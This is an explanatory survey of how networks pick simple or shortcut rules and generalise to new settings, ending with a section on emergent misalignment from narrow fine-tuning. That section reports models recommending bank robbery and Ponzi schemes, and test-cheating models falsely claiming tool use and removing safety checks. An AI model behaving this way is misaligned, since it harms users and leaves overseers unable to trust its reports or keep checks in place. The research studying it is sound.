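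They then searched for an activation function that would make the network use the photographs, and found one that did so to a considerable extent. The network was still less accurate than one trained on pictures where only the photograph mattered, and after long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search also needed a set of pictures in which the photograph was informative and the digit was not. With the opposite set, it found an activation function that favoured digits. The method can steer a network towards either clue, but a person has to supply examples that show which one to use.

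### How much data does the right rule need?

A larger collection of bird photographs contains more ducks in fields, so one might expect the shortcut to lose eventually. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the minimum description length principle to work out when this should happen. They treat a network as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost,

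cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and N is the number of training examples. D is the average number of excess bits per label, meaning the extra bits needed to record a label with the rule's help compared with the best possible predictions. If the photograph always settles the right answer, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time needs about 0.29 excess bits per label.

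As with the bracket-matching networks, the rule with the shorter description wins until there are enough examples for the more accurate one to overtake it. But here there are three rules, and the one people want is between the other two in both description length and accuracy.

The third kind of rule uses the quirks of particular settings. Suppose the photographs come from several nature reserves, and each reserve's camera leaves a faint mark in the corner. A network could learn to recognise the reserve from the mark and then apply whatever correlations hold there. For each possible label, its prediction would be

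sum over reserves of (chance that the photograph is from this reserve) × (chance of the label, given the photograph and the reserve)

This makes the best use of the training photographs, so it can correct errors that a network looking only at the bird would make. But the network has to memorise every mark, and the marks don't help in a reserve it hasn't seen. A network that cannot tell the reserves apart can only use the correlation that holds on average across all of them, so it learns the water shortcut.

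In this invented example, the shortcut takes 50 + 0.30N bits. A robust rule, which uses the bird itself and works in any reserve, takes 2,000 + 0.05N. A rule that also encodes each reserve's quirks takes 20,000 bits regardless of N, because it leaves no excess.

| Photographs (N) | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 2,050 | 20,000 |
| 7,800 | 2,390 | 2,390 | 20,000 |
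| 50,000 | 15,050 | 4,500 | 20,000 |
| 360,000 | 108,050 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,050 | 52,000 | 20,000 |

The robust rule takes 1,950 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per photograph, so its total is smaller after 1,950/0.25 = 7,800 photographs. The rule with quirks takes another 18,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 per photograph, so its total is smallest after 18,000/0.05 = 360,000. Between those numbers, a learner that minimises the total number of bits will choose the robust rule, which looks at the bird. With fewer than about 70 photographs, it will not learn even the shortcut, because recording the labels directly, at one bit each, takes fewer bits.

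More data of the same kind can therefore help at first and later do harm. With a million photographs, the learner fits its training data better than before, but it now depends on marks in the corner of the images.

More varied data widens the range of collection sizes at which the robust rule wins. If the collection included more ducks in fields, so that the water rule was wrong about 13% of the time, the water rule's excess would rise to about 0.55 bits and the robust rule would start to win at 3,900 photographs instead of 7,800. Photographs from more reserves would mean more marks to memorise. If that doubled the length of the rule with quirks to 40,000 bits, the robust rule would keep its lead up to 760,000 photographs. Varying the coin's position in CoinRun's training levels probably worked for a similar reason, since a player that simply ran to the end of the level would then have missed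 some of the coins.

The robust rule may also never have the lowest total. With these figures, the shortcut and the rule with quirks both total 20,000 bits at 66,500 photographs. If the robust rule took more than about 16,700 bits to describe, its total at that size would be above 20,000 bits, and one of the other two rules would have a lower total at every collection size.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

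Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not. Each picture belonged to one of two settings. Low digits were green and high digits red in one setting, and the colours were reversed in the other.

To study the shortcut, they put three-quarters of the pictures in one setting, so a network that looked only at colour could get 75% of the labels right, while one that read the digits could get them all right. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when it has few examples and switch to the digits when it has more.

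To study the rule with quirks, the researchers divided the pictures equally between the settings, which made colour useless by itself, and reversed 15% of the labels, so reading the digits could give at most 85% accuracy. They also put a watermark in the right-hand column of every picture, chosen from 50 patterns of 32 pixels that belonged to its setting. They coloured each digit according to its final label, reversed or not, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the setting from the watermark and then read the label from the colour without any errors.

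The predictions require a number of bits for each rule, but nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly a network learns. They shuffled the pictures' other features so that only one clue was useful, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and measured how badly each network predicted the next batch of labels. The total excess error before learning levels off estimates L. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

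They then trained ordinary networks on the full pictures with different amounts of data. To find out which clue a network was using, they shuffled the digits, colours or watermarks in the test pictures and measured how far accuracy fell. With more data, the networks switched from colour to digits, and from digits to watermarks, as predicted. The networks switched away from colour with less data when colour was less reliable, and needed more data to switch away from digits when there were more watermark patterns to memorise. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value.

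This is good evidence that the balance between description and error controls which clue these networks use, but weaker evidence that they actually minimise bits, because the estimate of L already comes from the learning speed of similar networks. The experiment does show that the speed at which networks learn each clue separately predicts which one they will use when both are present.

The theory also assumes that each rule uses only its own clue, so it predicts sudden switches. Real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of clues near the switching point. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks and simple images, because their estimates require training many networks from scratch. In photographs of real birds, many partly reliable clues overlap, so there may be no clear point where one replaces another.

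Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can safeguard a network against learning complicated quirks. This is true in their experiment but hard to use in practice. A developer would have to know where the robust rule's range begins and ends, and finding out requires test pictures that separate the bird from the background and the camera. A developer who has such pictures could also add them to the training data.

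### When a stronger bias helps

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, describe cases in which strengthening the simplicity bias improved results, although the colour and collage experiments might suggest that developers should weaken it. They modified three versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with text. Two were ResNets, a common design for image networks, in which they replaced ReLU with smoother functions. The third was a transformer, in which they rescaled certain weights.

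The measure of simplicity was a network's sensitivity to broad, gradual changes across a picture divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. After further training on small pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of 1.6. With the smoothest function tested, the ratio was 2.4.

One of their tests used iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The within-range scores below are for photographs like those in training, and the beyond-range scores are for photographs from new locations. Higher scores are better. For each network, the table compares the original setting with the one that had the best average.

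| Network | Change to the bias | Within range | Beyond range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 | stronger | 46.2 | 27.0 | 36.6 |
| ResNet-101 | none | 44.4 | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| ResNet-101 | stronger | 48.0 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| Transformer | none | 45.8 | 24.7 | 35.3 |
| Transformer | weaker | 46.9 | 26.6 | 36.7 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that a stronger bias can improve performance both within and beyond range. They report relative gains of 4.8%, 9.9% and 4.8% for the three networks, though the transformer's scores give a gain of 4.1%. But these are gains in the average of the within-range and beyond-range scores, and only ResNet-101 clearly supports the conclusion. ResNet-50 improved on familiar cameras and got slightly worse on new ones, although a still stronger bias raised its score on new cameras to 28.0. The transformer got its best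 average with a weaker bias. A stronger bias improved its score on new cameras about as much as the weaker one did, but lowered its score on familiar cameras.

The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, are more consistent. With a stronger bias, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.7% on the original test pictures, and from 90.2% to 92.3% on a separate collection with the same classes. But its accuracy fell from 41% to 27% on pictures altered by one standard method for causing errors. The drop agrees with what Shah and colleagues say about adversarial attacks, but the gain on the separate collection doesn't agree with what they say about new settings.

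The two-part cost could reconcile these gains with the failures caused by shortcuts. Suppose that strengthening the bias doubles the cost of describing every rule and leaves the cost of errors unchanged. In the invented example, both ends of the robust rule's range then double, to 15,600 and 720,000 photographs. A network trained on 500,000 photographs would switch from the quirks to the bird and become more reliable, while one trained on 10,000 would switch from the bird to the water and become less reliable.

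CLIP's earlier training may also matter. Marty and colleagues suggest that training on varied data first shortens the description of complex rules, because the network already contains some of the parts they need. If CLIP can already recognise feathers and feet, a rule based on them might take only 200 further bits to describe instead of 2,000. It would then beat the shortcut after 600 photographs. The main remaining danger would be that the network learns the quirks of particular cameras, which a stronger bias makes harder to learn.

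If this explanation is right, a stronger bias should help more on new cameras than on familiar ones. ResNet-101's relative improvement was larger on new cameras (13%) than on familiar ones (8%), but ResNet-50's was not, so the evidence from iWildCam is mixed. Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data, and Chang and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. A direct test would vary both in a single task.

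The meaning of "simple" also differs between the experiments. A lake that fills half the picture is a broad feature, so a network that ignores fine detail could come to depend more on the background. Researchers also designed the colour and collage tests to make unreliable whichever clue networks learned most easily, whereas new camera locations do not target any one correlation. A stronger bias towards simplicity may therefore help with ordinary changes of location and still make a network worse at recognising a duck in a field.

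### Keeping more than one rule

If several rules fit the tuning cases, a developer can keep more than one. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to networks that continue to adjust themselves while in use. These networks have no correct labels for the new pictures they receive, so they change some of their weights to make their own predictions more confident.

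Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because a network can be just as confident when it is wrong. A 99% prediction of "water bird" scores the same on confidence as a 99% prediction of "land bird", whichever is correct. Shamsi and colleagues ran an existing method, DeYO, five times on the same blurred photographs, changing only the random starting conditions. All five runs reached almost the same level of confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%.

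Their remedy is to keep three copies of the adjustable weights and combine their predictions. While the copies adapt, a penalty makes them less likely to respond to the same changes in a picture, so that they do not all rely on the same clue. The table compares this method with DeYO alone and with three copies without the penalty.

| Task | DeYO alone | Three copies | Three copies with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
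| Water birds and land birds | 86.5% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Coloured digits | 76.9% | 79.2% | 81.3% |

About half of each improvement comes from having three copies, and the rest from keeping them different. The method takes roughly three times as much computation when in use, and going beyond three copies added little in Shamsi and colleagues' test.

The remedy does not always beat older methods. On pictures with a mixture of 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, it scored 34.4% with a ResNet-50, while an older method called SAR scored 38.1% with a single copy. With a transformer, the remedy scored 61.4% and SAR 57.8%. The bird scores are averages over all the test photographs, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors involve ducks in fields. If all three copies started from a network that had learned only to look for water, making them disagree would not teach any of them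 what a duck looks like.

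## How do simple and flexible models compare on data from new settings?

Flexible models usually predict better than simple ones on new cases from the same source, but they often lose more accuracy when the cases come from a new source. Simple models sometimes predict better in these new settings, mainly when they combine the right quantities in the right way. Among image classifiers, however, the networks that are most accurate on familiar pictures tend to be the most accurate on unfamiliar ones too. In all these comparisons, accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned the mechanism behind the data. For example, one network predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

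### Straight lines against forests

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2023) compared straight-line fits with two flexible methods, a small neural network and a random forest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. The comparison used nine datasets, including the melting points of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weights of fish.

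Each straight line used only one input, but the researchers searched hard for it. Their program raised the original measurements to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied between two and five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times for each division of the data and kept the product that correlated best with the target. For the strength of concrete, one of these products was

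(cement^(1/2) × days^(1/4)) / (fine aggregate^(1/2) × water^(3/2))

so the line predicts stronger concrete when the mix has more cement or more time to harden, and weaker concrete when it has more water.

Muckley and colleagues tested generalisation within range by holding back cases at random. They tested it beyond range by sorting the cases into clusters with similar inputs and keeping whole clusters out of training. They split each dataset ten times in each way. They measured error as the typical (root-mean-square) error divided by the standard deviation of the true values in the test set. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always guesses the test set's average scores 1.

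| Test cases | Median error, straight line | Median error, flexible models | Share of tests the line won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| From new clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The straight lines had twice the error of the flexible models within range, but only about 5% more on new clusters. The flexible models' error more than doubled there, while the lines' error rose by about a fifth. Neither kind of model did well on the new clusters, since an error of 0.8 is not much better than guessing the average.

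Each tree in a random forest predicts an average of training values, so a forest trained on fish of up to 500 grams can never predict a weight above that, while a straight line can. On new clusters, the lines almost always predicted the weight of fish and the heat capacity of organic molecules better. In both cases, the search had found a single product that correlated very closely with the target. Muckley and colleagues suggest using this correlation as a rough guide to when a line will predict better.

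The comparison favored the lines in one respect, because the program chose each product by its performance on validation cases, which in the cluster tests came from clusters outside the training data. The flexible models in the main comparison did not have this help. In the experiments on learning equations, a few measurements from outside the training region also made it easier to find the right formula. When Muckley and colleagues gave the chosen product to the flexible models as an extra input, the models' performance on new clusters improved or stayed the same in most cases.

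The flexible models also used default settings, so careful tuning might have improved their predictions. Muckley and colleagues defend the defaults by arguing that tuning often improves predictions within the range of the training data but worsens predictions beyond it.

### Predicting the value of a gamble

Machine learning now predicts several kinds of human behaviour better than classic economic models do, including bargaining, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages (Liang, 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). But economists often have to predict the behaviour of people they have no data on, so they need to know whether this advantage lasts when a model trained on one group is applied to another.

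Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared simple and flexible models using gambles with two possible prizes. They collected answers from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Each person had named the sure amount of money they valued as much as a given gamble.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two flexible methods. In expected utility theory, people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and extra money is worth less to them the more they would already get. The version tested has one adjustable parameter. In cumulative prospect theory, people may also exaggerate or play down probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Its full form has four parameters. The flexible methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which relies most on the training cases that resemble the new one.

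When the researchers trained and tested on people from the same group, each flexible method beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's.

They then trained each model on one group, T, and tested it on another, d. The *transfer error* is

e(T, d) = average loss on the answers in d, using the model trained on T

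For the loss, they square the difference between the predicted and actual amounts, then report the square root of the average so that the error is in dollars. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also calculate two ratios. The *transfer shortfall* is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted directly to d. The *transfer deterioration* is the transfer error divided by the same model's error when fitted directly to d, so a value of 1 means that retraining the model on d would not reduce its error.

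The 44 groups form 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range across these pairs.

| Model | Transfer error in dollars | Shortfall | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
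| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

Andrews and colleagues prove that each range has at least an 86% chance, or (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 43/45, of containing the result for a new group. This assumes that the new group comes from the same wider population of groups as the other 44. When they relaxed this assumption in several ways, prospect theory still had the smaller errors in the worst cases.

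All four models did about equally well in the most favourable pairs, but in the unfavourable ones the flexible methods' errors were roughly twice as large as those of the theories. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, though rarely by much, and in its worst pair its error was almost 33 times as large. Expected utility, the least accurate of the four within groups, had the least to gain from retraining.

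### New people or new gambles?

Overfitting does not seem to be the main reason the flexible methods did badly in new settings. A forest might learn one group's habits, such as a dislike of certain digits, and apply them to people who don't share those habits. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with 30 of their groups, which came from a single study of different countries and nearly all of which had valued the same 28 gambles. If the flexible methods had mainly been learning each group's quirks, they should have done badly here too, but their ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable from those of the simple models.

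The researchers also regrouped the same study's data so that each group contained everyone's answers to one gamble. A model then had to learn from one gamble and predict the value of another. The theories' advantage was even larger than in the main comparison.

When every group values the same gambles, a model can do well by storing a typical answer for each one, as a lookup table would. Predicting the value of a new gamble requires a rule that relates one gamble to another. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a single training case, an even chance of $10 or nothing, which someone values at $3. A decision tree trained on this case predicts $3 for every gamble. Under expected utility theory, we can let the value of x dollars be x^a and solve

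½ × 10^a = 3^a

which gives an exponent of about 0.58. Now take a gamble with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, which someone values at $11. The theory's prediction is

(0.1 × 20^a + 0.9 × 10^a)^(1/a)

or just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble can't pay less than $10. The theory avoids this mistake because its formula always gives an amount between the two prizes.

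If this explanation is right, the forest's difficulties should be predictable from the gambles, without people's answers. Andrews and colleagues found that they largely were. In three of the 44 groups, every training gamble had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the forest was trained on one of these groups, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap between the forest and the theories.

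The number of parameters doesn't fully explain the theories' success. With four parameters, prospect theory can reproduce many patterns of answers, so it is nearly as flexible as a forest on gambles with two prizes. Its advantage seems to come from the way it combines prizes and probabilities, which applies to any such gamble. Similarly, learned equations extended well only when the network had the right building blocks.

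Like Muckley and colleagues, Andrews and colleagues used default settings for the flexible methods. They also tried choosing settings by testing on held-back cases from the training group, but this made predictions for other groups worse.

### Image classifiers on a line

Research on images gives less reason to prefer simple models. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues tested many image classifiers on pictures from the same source as their training data and on pictures from new sources. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the new sources against its accuracy on the original source, using scales that stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. For many collections of pictures, the points fell close to a straight line. Classifiers usually did worse on the new sources, but those that did best on the original source also did best on the new ones.

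If accuracies fall on such a line, a simple classifier that is less accurate than a large network on the old pictures should also be less accurate on the new ones. With the gambles, by contrast, the methods with the lowest error within a group made the largest errors elsewhere.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the line. The relationship was much weaker for some kinds of artificially damaged pictures and for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. On the slides, classifiers with similar accuracy on the old cases could differ widely in accuracy on the new ones.

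In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a collection on which the line holds is a poor test for shortcuts. Suppose the training photographs mostly show water birds on water, and the new ones mostly show them on land. Classifiers that rely more on the background will be more accurate on the old photographs and less accurate on the new ones, so the line should slope downwards. If it slopes steeply upwards, the new photographs probably don't reverse any correlation that matters much. By this argument, the line depends on the tests researchers chose as well as on the classifiers.

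### How unfamiliar are the new pictures?

Some networks do much better on new pictures than their accuracy on a standard test would predict. The largest version of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP model and an ordinary ResNet-101 both classified about 76% of the standard ImageNet test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored about 60% and the ResNet about 25%.

The ResNet was trained on ImageNet's photographs, so sketches were largely outside its tuning range. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, where sketches are common. The same test can therefore measure generalisation beyond the tuning range for one network and within it for another.

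Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a public collection of captioned pictures in place of OpenAI's private one. They first removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures. CLIP models trained on the rest still did well, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain most of their success.

A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), separated photographs from drawings, paintings and other renderings. CLIP models trained only on photographs did much worse on renderings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that much of CLIP's apparent success on unfamiliar styles came from examples of those styles in its training data. To recognize a sketch of a dog, CLIP doesn't need to have seen a nearly identical one, but it benefits greatly from having seen sketches.

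### Orbits without gravity

Simulated data avoid this uncertainty because researchers know what the training set contains and which rule produced it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used simulated planets to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned the rule behind its data.

They took the question from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict orbits very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

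F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, the model predicted their next positions. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

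The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. A much simpler method did well with the same share. It averaged the forces in the two most similar training cases, but judged similarity by the true state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

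In a larger experiment, the network learned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for short formulas to describe the network's predictions on five different samples.

| Sample | Formula that best described the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
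| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

In three of the five formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the search on a model that had access to the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than a single law.

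The strange formulas may not describe how the network makes its predictions, because a program that searches for formulas will return one even if the predictions are wrong in an irregular way. But if the network had computed the force from the masses and the distance, the search should have found something close to Newton's law.

The network may have had no way to know the masses, because a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet is also harder to move. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force measurements from each test system in the training data. Because the masses in a system never change, the force within it varies only with distance. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, each of which noticeably moves the other. The formula for its predictions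 was m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

The comparison with the simpler method is less fair because that method received the masses, positions and velocities directly, whereas the network had to infer them from a list of coordinates. The simpler method's success shows that the force is easy to predict from the right quantities, but not that another network would have found those quantities.

The network could also fit its training data without learning about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse, and the network could predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve. Kepler's rule and Newton's law are equally accurate within this tuning range, but only Newton's law still holds for a planet with a very heavy neighbour, whose path is not an exact ellipse.

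### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues found clearer evidence of what a network learns using the board game Othello, where players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and the position determines which moves are legal. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original training had required.

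An even simpler game shows that networks with the same perfect score can differ in ways the score doesn't measure. A counter stands on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay where it is. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on lists of moves, and all five then chose legal moves 100% of the time. They next gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few examples. A network that keeps track of the position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, an LSTM scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48.

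In Othello, the networks that did better on this kind of test were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more discs.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the orbit study, notes that it was still unclear why the transformer had failed to learn the law of gravity despite training on 20 billion tokens. The paper looks for an explanation in inductive biases, the preferences that a network's design and training give it. Earlier work supports this approach. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and others in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it, so it had much less left to discover. The transformer's failure therefore shows that accurate prediction of orbits was not enough to make it learn such a law, not that neural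 networks are unable to learn one.

### Games with unknown rules

Large AI systems have recently made rapid progress on tasks that are meant to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, the Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

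These scores are strong evidence that current systems can succeed at games whose rules nobody has explained to them, but they don't show whether the mechanism is simple. A system could get the same score by working out a short rule for each game, by combining many rules of thumb from similar games in its training data, or by trying many moves and remembering which ones helped. The difference in scores between the two harnesses also shows that the result depends partly on software outside the network.

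"The mechanism" could also mean either the whole network or the rule it works out for a particular game. GPT-6 Astra is a very large network, so a full description of it would be long, but the rule might be short. Researchers could look for such a rule by changing the game after the system has learned it, for example by making the board larger. A system that had found a short rule for moving pieces should still be able to use it, just as column addition works on longer numbers, while one that had only remembered successful moves would have to start again.

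## Why does training a language model on a narrow task change its behaviour elsewhere?

Training on a narrow task can change a language model's behaviour elsewhere because the training examples rarely show where the new behaviour should not apply. A change that affects every prompt fits the examples as well as one confined to the task, and it often seems easier to learn. The wider change can be useful, as when a model trained only on poems starts to answer questions, or harmful, as when a model trained on insecure code starts to recommend crimes. Researchers disagree about what mechanism spreads the change from one kind of prompt to another.

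### Poems that teach a model to answer questions

After pre-training, a language model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. If the prompt is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Developers usually fix this by instruction tuning, which is further training on many kinds of instruction paired with good responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried training on only one kind of instruction.

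Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on each of five datasets: 374 requests for short Python programs, 571 poems, and 1,000 each of school maths problems, recipes and chess games. They then gave the fine-tuned models a broad range of instructions. Another language model compared each one's answers with those of the same pretrained model after instruction tuning on 1,030 varied examples. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

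| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Llama-2's developers might have included instructions in its pre-training data, which would make its results less surprising. But OLMo's results were similar, and its developers did not intentionally include any instructions.

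The model trained on maths problems used the layout and notation of its training solutions when it answered similar problems. It answered most other questions in ordinary prose, but still tended to finish with four hash signs and a number, as every training solution did. The model trained on chess was an exception, and wrote out a game when asked how the US states got their names. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves.

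The pretrained models could apparently already match responses to instructions. When Hewitt and colleagues trained them on the varied responses without the instructions, the models won about 43% of comparisons. Before any tuning, Llama-2 gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction about 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning may therefore have needed to add little. To test this, the researchers wrote three rules that adjust the untuned model's probabilities for the next word. The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words and symbols by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on maths problems. Its answers were still much worse than those of a properly tuned model, but the three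 short rules had improved them a lot.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what developers intended. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

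In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they made a correct dataset, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

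Training on any of the datasets with wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, a user asked it for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Forgetting safety training during fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, which gave the model only a score for each of its own answers, with higher scores for wrong ones, so the model didn't need examples of malicious writing to copy.

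The difference between the effects of training on right and wrong answers is less clear when people wrote the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues also saw misalignment after training on ordinary human data, but in the safety-trained GPT-4o it appeared only once the model's answers had become noticeably incoherent. Some of the harm may therefore come from general damage to the model, regardless of what the training data contain.

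The effect also varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. With other models and datasets, the rate is a few per cent. When good and bad data were mixed, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the data was bad health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75%. Models trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but they became more likely to claim to have used tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks.

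### Is a general change easier to learn?

A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to distinguish medicine from everything else, much as quus needs an extra clause that plain addition does not. Research published in 2026 by Anna Soligo and colleagues supports this comparison. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this research found general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one topic, and that the general solution is more stable. A penalty for moving away from the original model suppressed the spread of misalignment to other topics, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

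Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the weight changes at each stage of training. Making the changes larger again partway through can move a network from one solution to another. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules that either reduced the size of the changes smoothly or repeatedly raised and lowered it. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and behaved better elsewhere than the other.

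On 24 test questions, the largest such difference was about 16 or 17 points out of 100. It shrank steadily as more questions were added, as it would if it came mostly from chance. No schedule produced a clearly better combination of training loss and broad behaviour. In most of the experiments, models that learned the bad data better were also more misaligned elsewhere.

This fits the idea that training finds the general solution first, but it is weak evidence that no other solution exists. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule doesn't change which answers training rewards. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a case where training found a narrower solution. In this experiment, strange system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) came before the bad examples. The resulting models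 misbehaved on the training topic or whenever the strange prompt was present, and much less elsewhere.

### A character from pre-training

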